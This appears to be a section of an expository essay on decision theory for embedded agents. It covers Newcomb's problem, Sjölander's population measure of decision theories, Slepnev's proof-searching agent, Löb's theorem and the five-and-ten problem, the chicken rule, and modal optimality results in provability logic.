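Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, since it does well only in a few complex environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which maximises expected reward using these same weights, gets the highest possible score. No program can compute K exactly, so the scores can only be approximated.

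A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the underlying machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. Even a small difference can change which choice scores higher. If the program for the Newcomb predictor that runs the policy were ten bits longer than the one for the predictor that looks at a degree, the first would have a weight of 1/1,025 in a comparison of the two. That is just below 0.001, so two-boxing would score higher. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions a convention that Legg and Hutter suggested, which is to use the universal machine with the fewest states.

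Another obstacle to using this measure for Newcomb-like problems is that Legg and Hutter's environments respond only to what the agent has done. They can't depend on what the agent's policy would do in situations that never came up, so the class excludes counterfactual mugging.

### The best program for a given machine

A few years before Legg and Hutter began this work, other AI researchers had proposed a more practical standard. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected to defining rationality as choosing the best action, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches the game to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They proposed asking which *program* does best on a given machine. For a program l, a machine M and a class of environments with probabilities p(E), the value is

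V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

and a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on M has a higher value. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, so the standard never asks for something no program can do. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain any representation of it.

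An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how the best program depends on the choice of environments. An agent has three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the agent knows it has 8 seconds, it should run the third procedure alone, according to their first theorem. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the third procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes it the better choice.

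Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard for comparing programs on different machines. A program meets this standard if, in complex enough environments, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any rival does on the original machine.

An ordinary extensional problem ignores how fast a program's code runs. Russell and Subramanian make speed part of the program's behaviour by having the program output an action at every time step, which may be a null action while it is still computing. A slow program therefore has different outputs from a fast one that reaches the same answer. Their environments respond only to these actions. A predictor that runs the program in advance would need access to the program itself, which their definition does not provide.

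### Decision theory as a variable

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers who argue about Newcomb's problem often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. The formulas of EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) rank acts. Sjölander also wants to rank the theories, using a single measure that applies to all of them.

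He uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random error term. The error terms are independent, and one complete set of their values represents one agent. To the usual variables he adds D, the decision theory an agent follows, and M, the agent's own model of the world. If D is EDT, the agent uses M to find the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. If D is CDT, the agent uses M to find the act with the highest average utility when an intervention makes everyone take it.

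Sjölander scores a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if an intervention set everyone's decision theory to d. The average weights each kind of agent by how common it is. The measure is meant for a policy-maker who can promote a way of making decisions through education or regulation and wants to know which one to choose.

Sjölander assumes that agents' models are correct wherever their theory relies on them, and that the decision theory affects utility only through the act. The second assumption excludes payoffs that depend on the rest of the policy or on the code. He proves that, under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as any theory that has everyone take the same act. EDT is such a theory because its followers all work from the same correct averages.

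The proof is short. Under the second assumption, the score of a theory that prescribes the same act for everyone is the average utility when everyone takes that act. CDT picks the act that maximizes this average. Someone who doubts that this average is the right standard will therefore learn little from the theorem.

Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises her own expected utility under an intervention instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking gives 60% of people a utility of 1 and abstaining gives them 0, while the reverse is true for the other 40%. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory, each person chooses the option that gives her a utility of 1, so the average is 1. Sjölander proves that under his two assumptions no theory scores higher.

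In this comparison, followers of the two theories have very different information. Under the first assumption, a follower of personal decision theory knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, while a follower of CDT works from averages for the whole population. Lewis's version of CDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so an agent who knew that smoking would be bad for her would abstain under that version too. Sjölander himself suspects that some writers have always meant CDT in the personal sense.

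### The effect of a theory on the prediction

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the predictor expected both boxes and 0 otherwise. The payoff is

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

The agent's act cannot affect the prediction, but in Sjölander's model her decision theory can, because the predictor might pick up signs of it in her eye movements, body language or neural activity. Her decision theory then affects the payoff through the prediction as well as through the act.

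Followers of CDT and of personal decision theory take both boxes. Followers of EDT take one, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two boxes when everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability when everyone follows EDT. Then

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = x − zΔ

so CDT scores higher only if Δ < x/z. With x = 1,000 and z = 1,000,000 the threshold is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

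| Δ | CDT's score minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | +$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | −$9,000 |
| 1 | −$999,000 |

An environment program fixes Δ in advance. `newcomb` calls the policy twice, so the prediction always matches the choice and Δ is exactly 1. If the predictor errs at random with probability e, Δ is 1 − 2e, which exceeds 0.001 when e is below 0.4995, the same threshold as before. If the predictor bases its prediction only on a degree the contestant already has, Δ is 0, however often the predictor is right. The weight w in the opening comparison of two predictors was also a value of Δ, since changing the policy changed the prediction in a fraction w of cases.

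The size of Δ with a real predictor depends on when the change of theory happens. Neal argues that a predictor could realistically exploit statistical patterns among contestants, and that taking both boxes is right against such a predictor. His contestant can reconsider the problem after the predictor has finished, but her conclusions can't alter the prediction. Sjölander's policy-maker intervenes much earlier. If schools taught everyone EDT, a predictor that studied people's histories might well notice the difference in more than one case in a thousand. A two-boxer can accept that such schooling would be beneficial and still deny that it makes taking one box rational.

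*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online essay by a decision theorist who defends a modified FDT, considers a series of increasingly capable predictors. It recommends taking both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, and usually also when the predictor is a perceptive human who judges people well by intuition. It recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the agent. On Sjölander's measure, the advice about the perceptive human is doubtful, because with these prizes it holds only if the agent's decision theory shifts that person's guess by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the essay's last case, the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, and it earns $1,001,000 by taking one box if it is and both boxes if it isn't.

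Randomising can also raise a theory's score. Let p be the probability that the theory has its followers take both boxes, and q(p) the resulting probability that the predictor expects this. The score is xp + z(1 − q(p)), and Sjölander shows that the best p can lie strictly between 0 and 1, where the slope of q equals x/z. Suppose the predictor runs a randomising policy twice and leaves the box empty only if both runs return "two boxes". Then q(p) = p², the best p is 0.0005, and the score is $1,000,000.25. The gain is larger if the predictor runs the policy a thousand times and follows the majority. A policy that takes both boxes 40% of the time will then almost certainly still get the million, and will average about $1,000,400. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations.

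### Opponents that respond to the policy

Sjölander's agents act independently of each other, and he leaves interactions between them to future work. A game that Slepnev described in 2011 shows how much such interactions can change the scores. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human and the other is a program that can simulate the human perfectly. The human does not know exactly how the program works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

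Suppose a policy takes the number it foresees and returns the number it writes. Here are three policies against three opponents, the last of whom knows the policy and chooses accordingly:

| Policy | Opponent always writes 5 | Opponent always writes 9 | Opponent responds to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the foreseen number | $5 | $1 | $1 |
| Always 5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Always 9 | $0 | $0 | $9 |

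The best-reply policy earns as much as any policy can against the two fixed opponents, but the least of the three policies against the opponent who responds. The problem is extensional because that opponent reacts only to what the policy would output. If a share r of opponents respond to the policy and the rest always write 5, the best-reply policy averages 5 − 4r dollars, "always 5" earns 5, and "always 9" averages 9r. "Always 9" is the best of the three when r exceeds 5/9.

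The program loses money because the human can predict what it will write. A program that could foresee the 9 but was known to write 5 regardless would not have faced a 9. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* generalises this point. A predictor that acts on what an agent would have done is in effect another player, whose move is a reply to the agent's policy. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers make fairer offers because they expect responders to reject greedy ones.

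A policy that does well on average in such games can do badly in a particular case. The essay's ransom example is like the blackmail case in the previous section, except that the predictor can err. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only after predicting that the company will pay $100 to recover it. A company that would refuse still loses its data if the extortionist misjudges it. If the data are worth $1,000,000, refusing scores higher if fewer than one refuser in 10,000 is misjudged.

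Commitment is risky against programs of the same kind. Two copies of "always 9" playing each other get nothing, while two copies of "always 5" get $5 each.

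## How can a deterministic program weigh actions it will not take?

The comparisons so far needed a modeller outside the problem to run `newcomb` once with a one-boxing policy and once with a two-boxing policy, then compare the payoffs. A program that has to choose from inside its world has only one output. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev gave such a program a way to compare its options by proving theorems about what each possible output would imply.

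### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's agent has the source code of both `agent()` and `world()`, and both are deterministic, so its only uncertainty is about what it has not yet worked out. Its algorithm is roughly this:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = DEFAULT, -infinity
    for proof in all_proofs_up_to(LIMIT):
        if proof proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
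            if u > best_payoff:
                best_action, best_payoff = a, u
    return best_action
```

`LIMIT` is a maximum proof length, so the search always ends. The code does not refer to any particular decision problem, because Slepnev wanted one agent that would do well in many worlds it had not seen.

In his program for Newcomb's problem, shown earlier, 1 stands for one box and 2 for both. The agent's search soon finds a short proof that `agent() == 1` implies `world() == 1000000`, because the opaque box then holds 1,000,000 and nothing is added. A similar proof shows that `agent() == 2` implies `world() == 1000`. Both proofs rely only on the fact that the two calls to `agent()` give the same output, not on the details of the agent's code. The agent compares the two payoffs and returns 1, so `world()` returns 1000000.

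Since "`agent() == 2`" is false, "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 5000000`" is also true. If the agent had proved that statement, it would have taken both boxes.

### Why the false premises do no harm

As long as Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves only true statements, the program cannot prove in PA that if it returns 2, the world pays 5,000,000. If it did, 5,000,000 would be the highest payoff on its list, so it would return 2. The world would then have to pay 5,000,000, but it pays only 1,000 when the program returns 2.

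The same argument works in any world. The agent takes the action in the theorem with the highest payoff, which makes the theorem's premise true, so it receives that payoff. It therefore gets at least as much as the payoff in any theorem it found. In Newcomb's problem, one of those theorems has a payoff of a million.

The agent also cannot prove that it won't take one of its own options, except perhaps in a proof so close to the length limit that there is no room to continue. From "`agent() != 2`", a few more lines prove "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == u`" for any u, including one higher than every other payoff on the list. The agent would then return 2 after proving that it would not. For the same reason, it cannot prove two different payoffs for one action, since together they would imply that it does not take that action. Nesov concluded in *Controlling Constant Programs* that the consequences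 of untaken actions look like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, even though they are not.

Anyone who follows this reasoning can work out that the agent returns 1. A reader of Slepnev's essay asked why the agent could not do the same, prove that it will not return 2, and run into a contradiction. The reader then realized, and Slepnev agreed, that the reasoning assumes PA is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem PA cannot prove. The complete record of the agent's run does prove its output, but it includes the whole search, so it is longer than any proof the agent examines.

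All this protects the payoff of the action the agent takes but gives much less assurance about the others. Another commenter imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that relies on a module to estimate the probability of statements about what each action implies. The module assigns 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5", so the agent takes action 2. Both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1, yet the agent receives 995 less than it could have.

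Slepnev's own agent would avoid this loss if `LIMIT` were high enough, because it would also find the genuine theorem that action 1 yields 1,000. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from December 2011, Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. Letting the agent act once it has found a payoff for every action would remove the need for a limit, but the agent may then act on a misleading theorem before it reaches the genuine one. A result in logic from 1955 explains how this can happen.

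### Löb's theorem

□P means "PA proves P". PA proves only true statements, so □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", is true for every statement P. Martin Löb showed that PA can prove this implication only when it can also prove P, which is when the implication is least useful.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's result again.

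The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- Axiom K: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- Axiom 4: PA proves □P → □□P.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. By a technique like quining, one can write a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to □S → P. In words, S is "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that PA proves □P → P. It can then prove each of these lines:

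1. S → (□S → P), by the definition of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □S → □P, from line 3, since □S implies □□S by axiom 4.
5. □S → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. S, because line 5 is equivalent to S.
7. □S, from line 6 by necessitation.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H equivalent to □H, the claim that H is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA proves □H → H directly from this equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. The only support for H is that a proof of it would make it true. Claims about an agent that acts on proofs can have the same structure.

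### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it wants is money. `world()` returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider an agent that spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

"`agent() == 5` implies `world() == x`, and `agent() == 10` implies `world() == y`"

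where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. It looks as though no such proof could exist.

Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the five and the world pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because the agent does not take the ten. So if P is provable, it is true. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and with enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

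Such a proof is called spurious, though every step in it is valid. The claim "taking the ten pays nothing" is true only because the agent acts on the proof and does not take the ten. Thinking longer does not help the agent, because its reasoning contains no mistake to find.

A forum post titled *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a proof of P may exist without this particular search finding it, since a search with a time limit may stop too soon. An agent that searches forever for P alone will find a proof if one exists, but it can only take the five or never stop, so it was never a sensible agent. The objection is a fair criticism of the short version of the argument. For a search with a limit, the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, such as the one Andrew Critch published in 2016.

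Slepnev had already built an example that avoids the difficulty. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, posted under his forum name (cousin_it, 2012), splits the agent in two. One program, Q, looks for a proof and passes it to the agent proper, which checks whether it is a valid proof that some action is best. If it is, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it solves the problem by its own means. Q searches all proofs for a proof of X, the statement that "if the agent takes the five the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5". If X is provable, Q will find a proof, because it looks for nothing else and does not stop until it finds one. The agent then checks the proof and takes the five, which makes X true. So PA proves □X → X and therefore X, and the agent ends up with $5.

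Every proof Q supplies is valid. As Nesov pointed out in a comment, its only fault is that it ignores the natural proofs and accepts only the spurious one. Even if an agent verifies every line it receives, whoever selects the proofs can still control its decision.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traced the problem to the comparison between actions. An agent that takes an action as soon as it proves that the action will pay at least $7 needs no theorem about the actions it does not take. The theorem it acts on cannot be true merely because its premise is false, since the premise is that the agent takes the action, and it does. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent can only take the ten. But someone has to choose the target. A target of $4 would allow either bill, and no action could be proved to meet a target of $12.

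Real agents rarely find the best option, let alone prove that it is best. Fallenstein showed that the difficulty also arises for an agent that is not a perfect maximiser, but takes a fallback option unless it can prove another action better. If the fallback is the ten, a spurious proof that the ten pays $1 is enough to make the agent switch to the five.

### The chicken rule

Nesov worked out a remedy in the spring of 2011. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

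If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never uses the rule, because using it would make a theorem false. The rule is still useful because it excludes certain proofs. PA easily proves that taking the ten pays 10. If it also proved that taking the ten pays 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. The Löb argument now fails, because a proof of P would lead the agent to take the ten and make P false.

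Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers correctly whether any given program halts. To learn whether a statement is provable, the agent asks whether a program that searches for its proof would ever stop. No length limit is needed. With S as the formal system, for instance PA, the agent does the following:

1. If S proves that `agent() != a` for some action a, return a.
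2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "`agent() == a` implies `world() == u`". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the code of `world` that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000. It proves no other payoff for either action. If it did, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action, and the agent would then take it, making the proof's conclusion false. So the agent takes one box. The same proof covers the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs.

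In general, if S proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action S proves best. Slepnev valued this as a definition of optimal choice for a deterministic program. The agent still has only one possible output, but S cannot prove which one before the agent acts.

Turing's argument shows that no computer can contain a halting oracle, but Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, described a version that an ordinary computer could run. Suppose the agent examines proofs in order of length, and the genuine proof of each action's payoff is at most L symbols long. If a spurious proof of a different payoff were also that short, the two could be combined into a proof, at most slightly longer than 2L, that the agent does not take the action. The agent therefore applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to this greater length before it compares payoffs. Proving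 that it does not take an action would trigger the rule and make the agent take it, so a sound system has no such proof within that length, and hence no spurious proof of L symbols or fewer.

The programmer has to know L in advance, which is easy in Newcomb's problem, where the genuine proofs do not depend on the agent's code. In other problems they might. A commenter noted that lengthening the protected search changes the agent's code and so could change L. Nesov agreed and replied that the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the change.

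The oracle agent also gives up when S cannot prove a payoff for one of its actions. Slepnev expected this to happen often in games where the players differ, and admitted he had no good account of such games. One reader suggested that the agent treat an unknown payoff as zero and carry on. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was unwilling to call the resulting choices optimal.

The chicken rule looks like a trick. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, complained that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule. In a later exchange, *a simple approach to 5 and 10*, a participant in the earlier work reported that the rule had proved unnecessary and that they had switched to provability logic.

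### The order of the search

A less drastic idea is for the agent to check short proofs first. In the five-and-ten problem, the genuine proofs are only a couple of lines long, so an agent that acts on the first payoffs it finds will take the ten. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can also be short, and that they get hardly any longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

cousin_it gives a way to exploit this. Insert a long calculation into `world` just before it returns 10. The genuine proof has to follow the calculation to the end. The spurious proof can skip it, because it never uses what happens when the agent takes the ten. If the calculation in fact ends in a payoff of 0, the agent may make the right choice on the strength of a spurious proof, and its success would be no evidence that it reasons well.

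Benson-Tilsen studied the order in which an agent checks possible payoffs. His agents have a halting oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, they go through a list of possible payoffs and record the first one that PA proves the action would lead to. They then take the action with the highest recorded payoff. PA can prove facts about the order of the lists.

Suppose the list for taking the five begins with 5, and the list for taking the ten begins with 0. If PA proved that the agent will not take the ten, it would also prove that taking the ten pays 0, and the agent would record that 0 before trying any other value. It would then take the five. PA can prove all this, so it proves that if it is provable that the agent will not take the ten, then the agent will not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent will not take the ten, so the agent takes the five and gets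 $5.

Now let both lists begin with 10. If PA proved that the agent will not take the ten, the agent would record 10 for taking it. Taking the five could at best tie with that, and Benson-Tilsen's tie-breaking rule would favour taking the ten if that came later in the list of actions. A proof that the agent leaves the ten would then lead it to take the ten, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

Benson-Tilsen proved that trying the highest possible payoff first, for every action, is the only order that guarantees the best available outcome whatever the actual payoffs are. This order has much the same effect as the chicken rule, because any action the agent could prove it will not take would receive the highest score. Other orders can succeed, but only in worlds whose payoffs happen to suit them.

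The result covers only a narrow class of agents, with fixed lists and an oracle that removes the difference between a proof existing and the agent finding it. Without information about the search order, PA often cannot prove that the agent will find a proof that exists, and the Löb argument fails. Benson-Tilsen called the theorem only "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs must limit what they know about themselves.

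### Randomness, and a case without a refutation

Many people first suggest making the agent slightly unpredictable. If it has a small chance of taking any action by accident, it can never prove that it will not take a particular action. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent 95% sure that it faces the ordinary five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof when it reasons about that case.

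Slepnev raised a different objection, about copies of the agent. If one random event disturbs both calls to the agent in Newcomb's problem, the modeller has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out itself. If separate events disturb the calls, an accidental choice of two boxes gives no evidence about the prediction, and the agent ends up reasoning much as it would under causal decision theory.

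The chicken rule, for its part, responds only to proofs that the agent will not take some action. A misleading conditional can do without one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes this world:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA_is_consistent else 0
    return 5
```

The agent returns 1 if PA proves "`agent() == 1` implies `world() == 10`", and 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so a program that simply returns 1 earns 10.

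Suppose the agent returns 1. Then PA proves that returning 1 yields 10. PA also proves that the agent returns 1, since it can verify that that proof exists. PA therefore proves that the world yields 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the world yields 0.

PA can formalize that whole argument, so it proves `agent() == 1` implies `world() == 0`. The agent returns 2 and earns 5. Yet PA does not prove that the agent will not return 1, because it would have to prove that a certain statement has no proof in PA. That would also prove PA consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. The post maintains that, as intuition suggests, returning 1 would not really have led to a payoff of 0.

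## On which problems does a proof-searching agent get the best outcome?

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal procedure that takes a description of an environment and of an agent in it, and identifies the best action open to that agent. They granted that nobody could run such a procedure, but thought that someone who cannot say what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to write programs that look for it in practice. Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle is a candidate for this procedure. Judging it requires comparing it with every possible rival on every problem of some kind, and provability logic makes this comparison precise enough to prove theorems about.

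### Agents and problems as formulas

Provability logic adds the box □, for "Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves", to the ordinary logic of "and", "not" and "if". It also uses ⊤ for a true sentence and ⊥ for a false one, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction. The standard system is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its distinctive axiom is Löb's theorem written in symbols, □(□P → P) → □P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, GL captures exactly what PA can prove about its own provability in this vocabulary. GL is also decidable, which means a program can always work out whether a formula follows from the axioms.

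Slepnev restated his agent in this logic, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. In the simplest case the agent either takes some action or does not, and the outcome is either good or bad. Let A be "the agent takes the action" and U be "the outcome is good". The agent takes the action if PA proves that doing so leads to the good outcome:

A ↔ □(A → U)

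The universe is another formula, which can mention A. Suppose the outcome is good only if the agent leaves the action alone, so that U ↔ ¬A. Substituting this gives A ↔ □(A → ¬A). Since "if A, then not A" amounts to "not A", the equation becomes

A ↔ □¬A

The agent takes the action if and only if PA proves that it does not, which we can write as A ↔ □¬A, where A means that the agent takes the action and □ means "PA proves". Suppose PA proves ¬A. Then PA also proves □¬A, and from the equivalence it proves A, which is a contradiction. So □¬A implies □⊥. Conversely, if PA proves a contradiction, it proves everything, including ¬A. So A is equivalent to □⊥, which is false because PA is consistent. The agent therefore does not take the action, and it gets the good outcome.

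A formula that solves an equation like this is called a fixed point. The same agent has these fixed points in four simple universes:

| Outcome is good | Equation for A | Fixed point | Agent takes the action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | A ↔ □(A → ⊤) | ⊤ | yes | good |
| never | A ↔ □(A → ⊥) | □⊥ | no | bad |
| if the agent takes the action | A ↔ □(A → A) | ⊤ | yes | good |
| if it does not | A ↔ □(A → ¬A) | □⊥ | no | good |

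The agent gets the good outcome wherever one is available.

### Why each pairing has exactly one outcome

An equation that defines a sentence A in terms of itself may have no solution, as with A ↔ ¬A, or may leave open whether A is true, as with A ↔ A. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that neither problem arises if every A on the right-hand side is inside a box. An algorithm can then find a solution (a fixed point) that does not mention A, and GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent.

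The reason is easiest to see by evaluating formulas on a ladder of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a simplified form of the possible-worlds models that logicians use for GL. At each level, □X is true if X is true at every lower level. Nothing lies below level 0, so every boxed statement is true there. For A ↔ □¬A, the values are

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | false | false | false |

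□¬A is false at every level above 0 because A is true at level 0. The value of a boxed formula at any level depends only on lower levels, so the values so far always determine the next one. The equation therefore has exactly one solution.

GL proves a formula with no variables if the formula is true at every level. The formula is true as a statement of arithmetic if it is true at every level from some point on. Here A is false at every level from some point on, so it is false as a statement of arithmetic, but PA cannot prove that it is false because A is true at level 0.

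Slepnev's model also covers any finite number of actions and outcomes, and Benja Fallenstein built on it to define agents and decision problems in general. An agent has one formula for each action, and a universe has one for each outcome, with the outcomes ranked from best to worst. GL must prove that exactly one formula in each list is true. A decision problem is a universe with a gap for the agent's action, and a modal agent is an agent with a gap for the universe. The problem may mention the agent's action outside a box, which corresponds to running the agent, but the agent may mention the universe only inside boxes, because an agent that ran its own universe would never finish. After each gap is filled with the other's formulas, the equations for the agent's action therefore mention that action only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem then gives every modal agent exactly one action,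 and so exactly one outcome, on every problem.

### No agent is best on every problem

Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Every problem in which the agent's action appears only outside boxes meets this condition.

For every modal agent, however, there is a provably extensional problem on which it misses the best outcome and some other modal agent gets it. Fallenstein's proof formalizes drnickbone's argument, described earlier. The problem gives the second-best outcome to programs that take the same action as the targeted agent, and the best outcome to all others. Instead of quining, the proof uses the fixed-point theorem to obtain a formula for what the targeted agent does on this same problem.

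One proof-searching agent uses PA, tries the best outcome first, and considers "left" before "right". On the problem built to target it, it goes left at level 0, right at level 1, and left at every later level. So it goes left and gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always outputs "right" gets the best. PA cannot prove that going right is better, because it cannot prove that the targeted agent goes left.

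One commenter replied that the rival only benefits from a fact the agent lacks, and that an agent given that fact could do as well. Fallenstein's positive result is based on the same idea.

### One axiom for each problem

For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that the proof-searching agent gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version for agents with a limit on proof length. In the version without a limit, the agent has a halting oracle and works like this:

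```
def agent():
    for outcome in outcomes_best_first:
        for action in actions:
            if PA_plus_phi proves "agent takes action implies outcome":
                return action
    return DEFAULT
```

The proof begins with programs that always take the same action. The program that always takes action i gets an outcome, f(i). Because the problem is extensional, every other agent that takes action i also gets f(i). So f is the true map from actions to outcomes, and its best outcome is the best any agent can reach.

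The axiom φ states this map. In the five-and-ten problem, φ is "the program that always takes the five gets 5, and the program that always takes the ten gets 10". In general, φ has one such clause for each action, and no clause mentions the agent that uses the axiom.

Let i* be the first action on the agent's list that leads to the best outcome. Suppose, inside PA with φ, that the agent takes i*. By provable extensionality it gets the same outcome as the program that always takes i*, and by φ that outcome is the best one. So PA with φ proves that if the agent takes i*, it gets the best outcome. The search stops at this theorem, if it has not stopped already.

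It remains to show that the agent cannot stop earlier on a misleading theorem. If it stopped earlier at "action i′ implies outcome j′", it would take i′. Since φ is true and PA proves only truths, the theorem would be true, and the agent would get j′. But j′ cannot be better than the best available outcome, and it cannot be that outcome either, because i* is the first action that leads there. So the agent takes i*.

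This argument does not exclude every spurious proof. Slepnev's version collects all the provable pairs of action and outcome before choosing. In a comment on it, Fallenstein pointed out that an agent in the five-and-ten problem may prove that it will take the ten, and therefore also prove that taking the five pays 10. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the ten, this spurious proof does no harm. Slepnev agreed that the correct claim is that the agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

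### How much the axiom does

"Optimal" here means getting the best outcome that any agent could get on a given problem. Optimal agents are easy to find, because every provably extensional problem has a best action, and a program that always outputs that action is optimal on it. The theorem adds that a single search procedure can turn true information about a problem into the right action, and that reasoning about itself does not cause it to choose wrongly.

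Supplying φ as the axiom, though, requires someone outside the problem to know the true map from actions to outcomes, and anyone who can write down that map can read the best action off it. The axiom also has to be true, since an agent reasoning from a false axiom could prove that an action leads to an outcome it doesn't produce.

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version that requires less information. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* states that, on a provably extensional problem, the agent does at least as well as any rival modal agent if the agent's proof system can establish the rival's action and outcome on that problem. The added axiom must again be true. If the rival takes action r and gets outcome s, the agent can prove by extensionality that it would also get s by taking r. Its search therefore stops at that theorem or an earlier one, and every earlier theorem has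 an outcome at least as good. The original result is the special case in which the rival always takes the best action.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axiom need not describe the problem or the rival at all. It can be a statement about PA's consistency, of the form

¬□ⁿ⊥

where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. With n = 1, this is the statement that PA is consistent. With n = 2, it means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, or in other words that PA remains consistent when one adds the n = 1 statement as an axiom. Each further box strengthens the claim in the same way.

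The ladder of levels shows why this is enough. □ⁿ⊥ is true only below level n, so the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ rules out those levels. If a formula has no variables and its boxes are nested at most d deep, it has the same value at every level from d up. When n is at least d, the formula therefore has the same value at all the remaining levels, and PA with the axiom proves it or its negation. The clauses of the true map are formulas of this kind, so a large enough n settles all of them. The underlying fact about consistency statements was already in the work of the logician George Boolos.

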